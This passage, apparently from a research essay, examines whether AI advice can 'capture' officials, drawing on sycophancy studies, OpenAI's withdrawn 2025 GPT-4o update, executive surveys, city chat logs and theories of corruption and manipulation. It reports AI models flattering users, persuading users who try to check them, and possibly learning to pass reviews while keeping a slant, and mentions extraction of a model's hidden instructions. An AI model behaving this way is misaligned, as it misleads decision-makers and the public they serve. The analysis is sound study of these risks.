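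Training a model directly on such ratings might strengthen the habits that put users at risk. Anthropic's scoring model seems less likely to have this effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the scoring model rated highest. The share of harmful answers changed little. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics implies that training on a reward with so little bias either way would leave the model's existing habits roughly unchanged.

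### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, is the best-documented case of a chatbot influencing people in a way its maker did not want. OpenAI, which then had 500 million weekly users, began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to make it flatter users less. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

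The update drew on users' ratings and also made more use of the model's memory of a user and of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, though the company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and a flattering model would easily pass a trial that measured whether users liked it. In its first statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

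Training may not have been the only cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix suggests that such instructions can at least reduce it.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had released a model with clearly "different goals than they want for it". OpenAI wanted people to like the new version, but it probably did not want the model to validate people's doubts or encourage impulsive acts, since it publicly withdrew the update within days and promised to let such problems block future releases.

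However, the evidence covers only what the model wrote, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people acted differently because of it. A minister who asked about a plan that weekend may have received more praise than the plan deserved, but nobody has shown that any official changed a decision as a result.

### What executives tell surveys

Surveys of executives mostly measure use of AI, which means asking it questions. Reliance means acting on its answers without checking them. Capture requires decisions to change, and even reliance may not change them, because the AI may recommend what the executive would have done anyway.

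The consulting firm Deloitte reports in its 2026 *Global Human Capital Trends* that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. The research surveyed more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries and included smaller surveys of particular groups, such as executives. "AI" here could be a chatbot or forecasting software, and "support" can range from tidying a memo to choosing a factory site.

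A second consulting firm, Capgemini, asked 500 top executives about using AI for strategic choices, such as mergers and entry into new markets. In its research institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), 17% said they used AI actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages, and another 42% said they used it selectively. Most of them used it mainly for research, summaries and office tasks.

Capgemini also asked executives what they do when AI contradicts their judgment. About 1% said they follow the AI, 16% overrule it, 27% discuss the matter with their team, and 56% go back to the AI to explain their own reasoning or rerun the analysis. An executive who explains her reasoning to a sycophantic model is telling it which answer she would like. Dubois and colleagues found much more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, so the model could come to agree with her without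 anyone finding out who was right. Capgemini also relays a warning from a Harvard study about the opposite problem, "persuasion bombing", in which a user's attempt to check an answer prompts the model to persuade further. In either case, the executive would think she had tested the advice.

Executives sound far more deferential to AI in a survey sponsored by the software company SAP. SAP's press release *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reports that 44% of 300 top executives at large American companies said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned. The executives were predicting their own actions, and SAP sells AI products. SAP also describes another result inconsistently. According to the press release, 74% have more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends, but a graphic about the same survey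 in SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025) compares AI with colleagues and friends, and only for business advice. The difference matters because an executive who prefers a chatbot's business advice to her finance director's may be losing a useful critic, whereas preferring it to her sister's is sensible.

People can use AI for decisions without trusting it much. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, play some part in their organization's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents.

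Capgemini Research Institute reports that the investment firm General Atlantic has added a non-voting AI called Ada, which analyzes 45 years of deal data, to its five-person investment committee, and that Ada agrees with the team 80 to 90% of the time. High agreement could mean that Ada is accurate, or that it has learned the firm's habits. To find out whether Ada influences the committee's decisions, the firm would have to check how often the committee changed its mind after Ada disagreed.

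### Ministers and heads of government

Several national leaders have described how they use chatbots. In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told *Dagens industri* that he regularly consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a "second opinion", PC Gamer reported. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, uses AI to summarize articles, look for connections and watch for particular events. In European Pravda's *Премьер Эстонии рассказал, что использует ИИ в своей работе* (2026), he said that AI does in five minutes what used to take half a day, but warned that its output can read smoothly and still be wrong, so everything needs checking. The more carefully he checks, the less time he saves, which gives him a reason to check less. This is one way that use can turn into habitual reliance.

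South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, made a rarer kind of disclosure when he posted an answer from Google's Gemini. The answer supported his position against critics who had argued that inviting the heads of two investigative agencies to Cabinet meetings could undermine the agencies' independence. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make a government decision, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). An opposition lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, accused him of wording his question to get a favorable response. She said Gemini had produced a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the officials' attendance could threaten their political neutrality.

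If the same model gave each politician a supportive answer, that would be consistent with sycophancy, but their questions may have differed in substance, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Lee was defending a position he already held, so the episode is evidence of use but only weak evidence of reliance. Better evidence of reliance comes from before he took office, when he said that he depended on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

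American politicians have been less specific. According to The Korea Times, President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI but did not want to say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville said that on long drives he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people.

One second-hand report concerns a specific decision. *Ваше слово, товарищ браузер*, an article from the Russian state outlet Vesti, relays a story it attributes to *TIME*. An official who was present reportedly said that in December 2025 Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States seized their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would probably celebrate, and Trump ordered the operation the following month. Even if the account is accurate, the order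 of events doesn't prove that the answer influenced his decision. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and it is unknown whether a discouraging answer would have stopped him.

The most serious allegation of over-reliance concerns a school in Minab, Iran, where an American missile killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, on the first day of the 2026 war. According to Vesti, a Bloomberg investigation blames the strike on reliance on Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that includes Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike terrible but said that a human makes the final decision. Vesti objects that the system supplies targets so quickly that people have less time to check them.

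*New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business. Both use AI privately, though, and Narayan does background research with it, which could inform his work.

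Even ministers who avoid chatbots may receive advice that AI has filtered. Tech.eu reports that the British government used an AI tool called Consult to analyze more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector.

Official rules on AI often focus on who writes the text. *Government departments are using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that several Irish ministers told parliament their departments do not let AI generate official documents. The enterprise department does allow AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", provided staff make their own value judgments. A ban on AI-written memos would not stop an official from adopting a model's framing and writing the memo herself.

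### Chat logs from two city halls

For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state and obtained thousands of pages. The article concentrates on Bellingham and Everett, which responded fastest and most fully.

Most of the tasks were mundane, such as fixing spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. But staff also asked for feedback on policy, and ChatGPT often flattered them. It called reports and policies "excellent" and "well-crafted", and praised a zoning proposal for a low-income neighborhood as "thoughtfully designed". Another Everett employee uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. The framing ChatGPT learned in training could matter more here than flattery, because its answer might determine which questions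 the city discussed.

Staff did catch errors. When ChatGPT sorted 29 public comments on Everett's development plan, it reported significant concern about rapid growth. An employee who had read the comments replied that they mostly supported more housing, and ChatGPT responded that it would correct its analysis. The employee was probably right, but a sycophantic model might have agreed just as readily with someone who was wrong. The employee could check the result only because there were few enough comments to read, which nobody could do with 50,000.

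Sanford compared the logs with published documents to see how much of the text came from ChatGPT. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation at least partly matched ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT wrote all of a letter in which Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urged a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. Neither letter shows that AI changed a city's position. A member of Franklin's administration had prompted the drone letter with three sentences, and Franklin was comfortable with her team using AI in this way. Comparing text can also miss AI's influence, because an official could rewrite every sentence of a draft and still take its main idea from the model.

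People can also bring their own bias to AI tools. According to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, a Bellingham employee allegedly used ChatGPT to favor one vendor for a city contract, which led to an investigation.

The cities released no chats by elected officials. Lund said she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor but had not logged in, so her conversations were not saved. She considers that work "transitory", meaning that officials need not keep records of it for long. She says she now makes sure to log in.

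### Records that would allow a test

To test for capture, an investigator would need to know what an official would have decided without the AI. The chat log can provide partial evidence if it preserves the exact wording of each question, the documents the official uploaded, the full answer, the model version and its standing instructions. Reviewers could then put the question to the same model in neutral and opposite forms. Answers that followed the wording would suggest sycophancy. If they leaned the same way every time, the model might have a fixed slant, or the evidence might favor that side. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to the prompts as well as the results, because both the prompts and the model's design determine the answer.

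The investigator would also need a record of the official's decisions from before she consulted the model. Suppose a regulator makes provisional decisions on 200 license applications, consults an AI, and then changes 30 of them. If 15 become approvals and 15 become rejections, the advice has influenced her without favoring applicants overall. If 27 become approvals and three become rejections, she has approved 24 more applications than she would have alone, or 12% of all applications. Where offices adopt AI at different times, researchers could also compare them, as Ash and colleagues compared judges who took the economics course in different years.

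Deloitte recommends that companies log every disagreement between humans and AI, and a ministry could do the same for disagreements between its staff and AI. Over several years, the log would show whose advice the minister followed and whether she had stopped consulting a skeptical deputy. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers tentative evidence of the second effect.

Governments often keep officials' AI chats private or don't save them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld Kyle's full ChatGPT history when someone requested it (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). Pennsylvania's open records office largely upheld the state's refusal to release employees' ChatGPT logs (WVIA, *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*, 2026). The governor's office had argued that the chats were personal working papers and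 internal discussions that came before a decision. A test for capture would need those discussions, although officials have a fair reason to want privacy while they think. An independent auditor could read the logs without publishing them.

US federal agencies follow the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Whether they must keep a prompt or an answer depends partly on whether anyone relied on it to make a decision. Rough notes that an employee neither shares nor relies on count as personal files. Someone therefore has to judge whether the AI influenced a decision before the agency is required to keep the evidence of that influence.

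Australia's Department of Finance has a similar rule. Staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, but not routine drafting or summarizing that they have reviewed, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The rule works only if officials notice the influence, and most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the slanted suggestions were balanced. An agency that logged every conversation automatically would not need officials to notice it.

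## Whether a diagnosis of capture requires intent

Detailed records could show that AI advice had shifted an official's decisions in one direction and that the shift had harmed the public, but people could still disagree about whether to call that capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it is capture only if the party that gained set out to cause the change, so unplanned influence never qualifies, however large.

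### Why some scholars insist on intent

Every rule benefits someone, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who called this a "lurking danger of tautology", and give an example from workplace safety. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that they liked the standard because newcomers would have to pay too. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also survive because the public supports it, or because American laws are hard to change. Proof that the firms had worked to keep the standard would help distinguish these explanations.

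Wrongly diagnosing capture matters because people who allege it often want to abolish the agency. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one columnist called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a rubber stamp for BP. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, summarizes research by Christopher Carrigan that complicates the charge. Some of the pressure to favor the industry came from voters and from elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict. Abolishing the agency would not have removed that pressure.

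Evidence of intent guards against such mistakes only indirectly, as a clue to what caused a decision, and it can mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view.

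Researchers could not experiment on the railroad commission, but they can often test the effect of AI advice directly. When they can, requiring proof of intent adds little protection against wrongly identifying the advice as the cause. A diagnosis of capture still requires evidence that the public lost out.

A second argument comes from the word itself. "Captured" seems to imply a captor, much as "murdered" implies a murderer, but a captor need not intend the capture. Geologists say that one river captures another when it erodes into the other's valley and takes over its upper waters, which happens without any plan. Similarly, someone who calls an official captured has to say whose interest or outlook she now serves, but doesn't have to claim that they schemed for it.

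The third, more practical argument is that a captor who plans will adapt to safeguards, unlike an unintended bias. Suppose a ministry's independent reviewers catch 60% of the slanted answers its model gives. If the slant came from training, they will probably catch about 60% next year as well. A lobby that had planted the slant would find out which answers got through and concentrate on those.

This difference is one of degree. Developers keep retraining their models, and if they used the reviewers' verdicts as a training signal, the model could learn to pass the review while keeping much of its slant. An interested party may also notice an unplanned drift and start to exploit it. Olney, for example, expected the commission to drift toward the railroads by itself, so he advised them to "utilize" it.

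Finally, punishment requires someone to blame. A court can fine a company that bribes a supervisor, but it has no one to fine when the cause is a habit of mind. This is a good reason to require intent before punishing anyone for capture, but a weaker reason to require it before diagnosing capture, because a diagnosis may lead only to a change of procedure. Governments also penalize some conduct regardless of motive. For example, a rule against officials owning shares in companies affected by their decisions applies even to an official who would have decided honestly.

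### Corruption without corrupt motives

Whether anyone intended the result makes little difference to the people affected. Suppose pesticide regulators in two countries use AI models whose advice is slanted toward looser limits. A chemical company paid for the slant in one country, while in the other it arose in training. Farm workers in both countries are exposed to the same chemicals, and both regulators have lost the same degree of control over their own judgment.

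Yet a budget cut or an honest mistake could expose the workers to the same chemicals, and nobody would call that capture. Equal harm is a reason to take unplanned influence as seriously as intentional capture, but whether it should be called capture depends on whether it works in a similar way.

Requiring intent also rewards people who hide it or avoid finding out what their product does. Carpenter and Moss's view that false alarms are the bigger problem was about industries and American agencies, where accusations of capture were common. It may not apply to AI advice, because outsiders have a harder time obtaining a developer's training records than records of a lobbyist's meetings with an agency.

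Theories of corruption offer a more developed alternative. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2018) draws on the case of five American senators who intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings and loan owner who had contributed to their campaigns. At least some of the senators did not seem to have corrupt motives, since raising money and helping constituents are part of a senator's job. Thompson thinks such conduct can damage democracy at least as much as bribery does.

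He breaks corruption down into a gain for the official, an advantage for someone outside the institution, and a connection between them. In a bribe, the gain is personal, the advantage is a particular favor, and the connection is a motive. In institutional corruption, the gain is something the official needs for the job, such as campaign money, and the advantage is usually access. The connection is "an institutional tendency, not an individual motive", so an investigator has to show only that the official accepted the gain and gave the advantage under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. Many real cases mix the two kinds of corruption.

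Thompson's account of corruption requires a beneficiary but not a bad motive, so it would fit some uses of AI well. Suppose a developer gives a short-staffed ministry free software, and the ministry starts routinely consulting the developer about AI regulation. The ministry has gained something it needs for its work, the developer has better access than its critics, and neither need have a bad motive. The account fits less well if the ministry's model favors fishing companies, because the ministry's gain then comes from the developer while the advantage goes to the fishing companies. If no outside party is better off, there is no advantage to connect to the gain.

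Other theorists in his survey disagree about how much individuals matter. The philosopher Seumas Miller counts a practice that undermines an institution as corruption only if the person in the institutional role intended or foresaw the effect, or could have avoided contributing to it. He calls the damage "corrosion" when nobody is at fault, as when a court system declines over decades because its funding shrinks, perhaps without anyone noticing. By this standard, a minister who kept relying on a model after her staff had warned her about its slant could be corrupting her office, even though nobody had captured her. If nobody could have known about the slant, her office would only be corroding. Maria Paola Ferretti goes further, arguing that institutional corruption can always be traced back to culpable individuals.

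Lawrence Lessig comes closest to describing habitual reliance. He calls it dependence corruption when an institution or individual comes to depend on something other than what it was meant to depend on. In his view, the American Congress should depend on the people alone, but its members have come to depend on the few who fund their campaigns. This idea is attractive because the dependence is visible in the records, so an investigator need not prove what it led to. A minister who consults a chatbot before every decision, and no longer consults her department, plainly depends on something her office was not designed around, but so did the first ministers to rely on computers. Miller would count dependence as corruption only if it undermines the institution's purposes or the people who serve it, which seems right for AI advice as well.

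In the earlier paper *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson suggests that institutional corruption gets too little attention because those involved are often respectable officials doing their jobs, and the law and the public more readily condemn people who have bad motives.

### Manipulation without a plan

Philosophers have had a parallel argument about manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the popular view that manipulation is always hidden. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, Janice books a trip to New York, and her father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He manipulates her openly, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a pushy car salesman was manipulating a customer would depend on whether the customer noticed what he was doing.

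Klenk proposes two conditions instead. A person acts manipulatively toward someone if and only if

1. he aims for her to do, think or feel something, by some method; and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk called this "careless influence", but carelessness alone is not enough, because the first condition still requires an aim. The father is trying hard to keep Janice at home and is careless only about whether guilt is a good reason for her to stay. A model with no goal of its own would not meet the first condition unless "aim" meant something weaker than intention.

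Klenk later weakened it in this way. His blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) replaces the aim with a function and calls the second condition "indifference", because "careless" had made people think of laziness. An influence can now be "non-accidental despite being non-intentional". YouTube's system for choosing the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and no goal of showing viewers good reasons to watch explains its choices. Klenk therefore counts its influence as manipulative whatever its designers intended. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* reaches a similar position because algorithms do not seem to have intentions and their creators need not have manipulative ones. Klenk also cites a related account by Pepp and co-authors. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk turns from the manipulator to the person influenced. He argues that an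 injustice explains manipulated behavior, and that the injustice need not involve anyone's intention.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, agrees that algorithms can wrong people by selecting what they see on social media, but argues that "manipulation" is the wrong diagnosis. He looks for a different explanation of the wrong because standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing in such cases. Klenk concedes that his own view risks classing too much generative AI as manipulative.

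A chatbot trained on human approval illustrates the risk. If raters reward flattery, the chatbot gives the answers it does because they please people. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters also preferred truthful answers, and raters may like an answer because it gives them good reasons. The chatbot would then give the same answer partly because it flatters and partly because of the reasons in it. Klenk suggests comparing the method actually used with the one that would have been chosen to reveal reasons, and an auditor could try this comparison with a model. He does not say how large a difference would make the advice manipulative.

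Even if Klenk is right, capture doesn't follow, because manipulation depends on how a person is influenced, while capture depends on whose interest her decisions come to serve. For example, an aide could manipulate a minister into doing her duty. The debate does show that people can lose some control over their own reasoning without anyone planning it, which removes one reason to think that unplanned influence must be harmless to the decision-maker.

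### Whose interest does the advice serve?

The hardest question about capture by AI is therefore who the captor would be. A sycophantic model tends to agree with whoever is using it, so its advice doesn't favor any one party in the long run. The developer may gain if flattered officials keep using the product, but that gain doesn't depend on what they decide.

Saying that a flattered minister has been captured by herself stretches the word too far. Suppose she is 70% sure that a higher fuel tax would fail, and good advice would have brought her down to 40%. A sycophantic model leaves her at 75%. She has hardly moved since last year, so there is no shift for a captor to have caused, but she is 35 points more confident than she would have been after good advice. The model has stopped her from correcting a mistake, which "entrenchment" describes better than "capture" does.

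Entrenchment can still serve a captor. If the oil industry had won the minister over before she started using the chatbot, a sycophantic model would help keep her on the industry's side. The industry would be the captor, and the model would be one reason the capture lasted.

Trained framing has the opposite difficulty, because it has a direction but may have no beneficiary. Noll's point implies that someone will gain from almost any slant, so a beneficiary has to mean a party that gains regularly across many decisions. The fashionable business advice that Romasanta and colleagues found has no such beneficiary, whereas a slant toward AI does. A preference for gradual reform is an intermediate case. Delay helps whoever benefits from the present rules, but they may be landlords in one decision and tenants in the next.

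A consistent slant is not a fault in itself either, and consistency alone does not make it capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of deliberate framing reply that a doctor often cannot present a decision without steering the patient toward one option. A model that briefs ministers can't avoid this either, since it has to put something first.

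Different words therefore suit different patterns:

| Pattern of advice | Direction | Who gains | Closest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with whoever asks | Follows the user | Varies with the user | Entrenchment |
| Same slant for everyone, no regular winner | Fixed | Varies with the decision | Bias |
| Same slant for everyone, one regular winner | Fixed | The same party each time | Capture, if it needs no intent |
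| No slant, but nobody checks it | None | Nobody in particular | Dependence |

A single official can fit more than one row. Dependence makes the other three worse, because an official who checks nothing will not notice that her adviser always agrees with her or always favors the same companies.

### Developers, ministries and funders

Even if an AI model has no intent, someone who shapes its advice might. An industry group that paid for slanted instructions or training examples would be an ordinary captor under Carpenter and Moss's definition as it stands. Moss and Carpenter describe a human version of this, from a chapter by the economist Luigi Zingales. If special interests captured academic economists, regulators who relied on those economists could end up serving the same interests without being corrupted themselves.

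The ministry could also cause the problem. An adviser might have the department's AI assistant set up to "support the minister's program", hoping only to save time on drafts. The assistant would then supply arguments for whatever the minister had already decided. The adviser would have intended that support but not the resulting mistakes.

Developers are harder to classify. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that AI systems may learn manipulative behavior in several settings without their designers intending it. However, since OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update in 2025, no large developer can claim to be unaware of sycophancy. A developer that trains on user approval today foresees, or at least should foresee, that its model will sometimes agree too readily. But it may not foresee, let alone intend, that a particular regulator will misjudge a particular bank.

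Training for approval might stand in for intent, because it selects answers for their effect on people. An AI model gives a flattering answer because similar answers won approval before, much as a salesman keeps using a line that works. On Klenk's later view, this selection is enough for the influence to count as non-accidental.

But training selects for approval. A bank that offers jobs to its supervisors in the hope of lenient treatment needs that treatment because its profit depends on it. When a model is trained on thumbs-up ratings, a minister's rating counts the same even if she changes no policy. Approval training can therefore stand in for an intent to please her, but not for an intent to change what she decides. That would be different if a developer rewarded a model whenever users followed its recommendations, because training would then select for changed decisions, though still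 not for changes that favored any particular party.

### A test that leaves intent out

A definition without intent needs something else to keep it from covering every influence on an official. It could require four conditions, all of them lasting over many decisions:

1. **Steady direction.** The advice moves decisions toward the same party or outlook, even for officials who began with different views.
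2. **Dependence.** The official no longer checks the source against others, and her decisions would change if she lost it or replaced it.
3. **Resistance to contrary evidence.** She keeps to her conclusion when good evidence against it reaches her office, or the source filters that evidence out before she sees it.
4. **Departure from the mandate.** Her decisions move away from what her office exists to do.

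Each condition excludes cases that the others would allow. A committed ideologue may meet the first, third and fourth conditions but not the second, because she would decide the same way without her advisers. This helps with the problem that troubled Kwak, which is that stubbornness alone does not distinguish a captured official from an ideologue. An official who relies on an excellent expert meets the second condition, but she changes her mind when the expert's evidence changes. An official who depends on a sycophantic model fails the first, because her successor would get the opposite advice. A minister for veterans whose advisers always favor veterans is probably just doing her job.

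The second condition also means that the test does not cover bribery, because a bribed official may know what the evidence says without an adviser's help. Material capture has its own signs, and the older definition, which requires intent, suits it well.

Departure from the mandate is the condition most open to dispute. Democracy Journal (2015) observes, in a discussion of Wallach's review, that anyone who complains that a regulator favors Goldman Sachs over the public must believe that a public interest exists. Removing intent from the definition does not make that interest easier to identify. It may make the diagnosis depend more on identifying it correctly, because investigators can no longer catch a mistake about the public interest by asking whether anyone tried to subvert it. The test therefore works best where a law specifies fairly exactly what the official must do. It could not have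 settled the argument over the judges' economics course, because people disagree about which rulings the law required.

Investigators would also have to judge decisions by what the official could have known at the time, because a bad outcome may be bad luck. Kwak gives the example of an American football team that gambles on gaining one last yard and fails, but may still have been right to try.

### Three versions of one minister

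In a hypothetical case, a fisheries minister sets a yearly catch limit for each of 40 fish stocks. The law forbids any limit above what the stock can replace, as estimated by independent surveys. An AI model writes her briefings. In every version of the case, she raises 18 limits, the same few trawler companies profit, and none of them has tried to influence her or the model.

In the first version, she takes office convinced that the surveys undercount fish, and she says so whenever she asks the model a question. The model flatters her by supplying arguments for her view, and she stops inviting the chief scientist to meetings. The surveys support only four of the 18 increases.

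In the second version, the minister has no opinion when she takes office, but the model frames every question the same way. Its briefings always open with the jobs at risk this year and seldom mention that there would be fewer fish in later seasons. She sees the scientists' warnings only in the model's summaries, which make them sound routine. Again, the surveys support only four of the increases.

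In the third version, the model informs her well. The surveys show that all 18 stocks have recovered, and the model reports this with the margins of error. When a corrected survey shows that two stocks are still low, she lowers their limits again.

| | Flattered | Steadily framed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady direction | No: a minister with the opposite view would cut limits | Yes | No: it follows the surveys |
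| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to contrary evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Increases that break the law | 14 | 14 | None |
| Verdict without intent | Entrenchment | Capture | Neither |
| Carpenter and Moss's definition | Not capture | Not capture | Not capture |

Anyone who looked only at who gained would find capture in all three versions, which is the mistake Carpenter and Moss want to prevent. Under their definition, none of the three is capture. That is right for the well-informed minister, but the same result applies to the steadily framed minister, even though she broke the law 14 times and the same companies gained each time. Carpenter and Moss could answer that her case can be called something else, such as bias or negligence, and that her ministry can correct the problem whatever it is called. That answer is fair as long as somebody investigates, but an agency that looks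 for trouble only where it suspects a plot would not investigate her case.

An investigator could tell the first two versions apart by giving the same model to an official who distrusts the trawler companies and seeing whether her limits rose or fell.

If the trawler companies' trade association paid for the slant in the second version, the case then also meets Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the law provides a measure of the public interest, the limits moved away from it, and the association acted to cause the shift. In the first version, the association might long ago have persuaded the minister that the surveys were wrong. If it did so deliberately and for its own benefit, it captured her then, and the model has only helped to keep her captured.

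### How the remedies differ

Switching to another model won't solve the flattered minister's problem if the new model flatters her too. She needs to hear from someone who disagrees. Her office could reword her questions neutrally, bring the chief scientist back into meetings, and ask a member of staff to argue the opposite case. Moss and Carpenter list such devil's advocates, along with independent experts from varied backgrounds, among the ways to prevent capture, and neither measure requires finding a culprit.

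Asking neutral questions would do little for the minister whose advice was steadily framed, because she had no opinion to hide. Her ministry could require every briefing to compare this year's jobs with later years' catches, and have the survey results sent to her directly. It could also replace the model with one that does not share the slant. Unlike flattery, the slant will carry over to the next minister if the ministry does nothing.

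The well-informed minister needs no correction, though she would be wise to keep enough scientists to notice if the model got worse. Relying on outside information can be the best choice available. Moss and Carpenter cite Nolan McCarty's argument that when a subject is complex, relying on the industry's expertise may serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

Thompson's account adds a complication for both ministers who went wrong. Institutional corruption grows out of something the institution needs, so a reformer has to meet that need in another way. The ministry uses the model because it has too few people to write 40 briefings. If it banned the model without hiring anyone, it might end up accepting briefings from the trawler companies.

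When there is a captor, the ministry has more to do. It can cancel the contract and seek penalties, steps that would be unfair to a developer that had planned nothing. It should keep some of its checks secret, because the association will study those it knows about. It also has to look beyond the model, because an association that loses one route of influence may try another, such as paying for the surveys.
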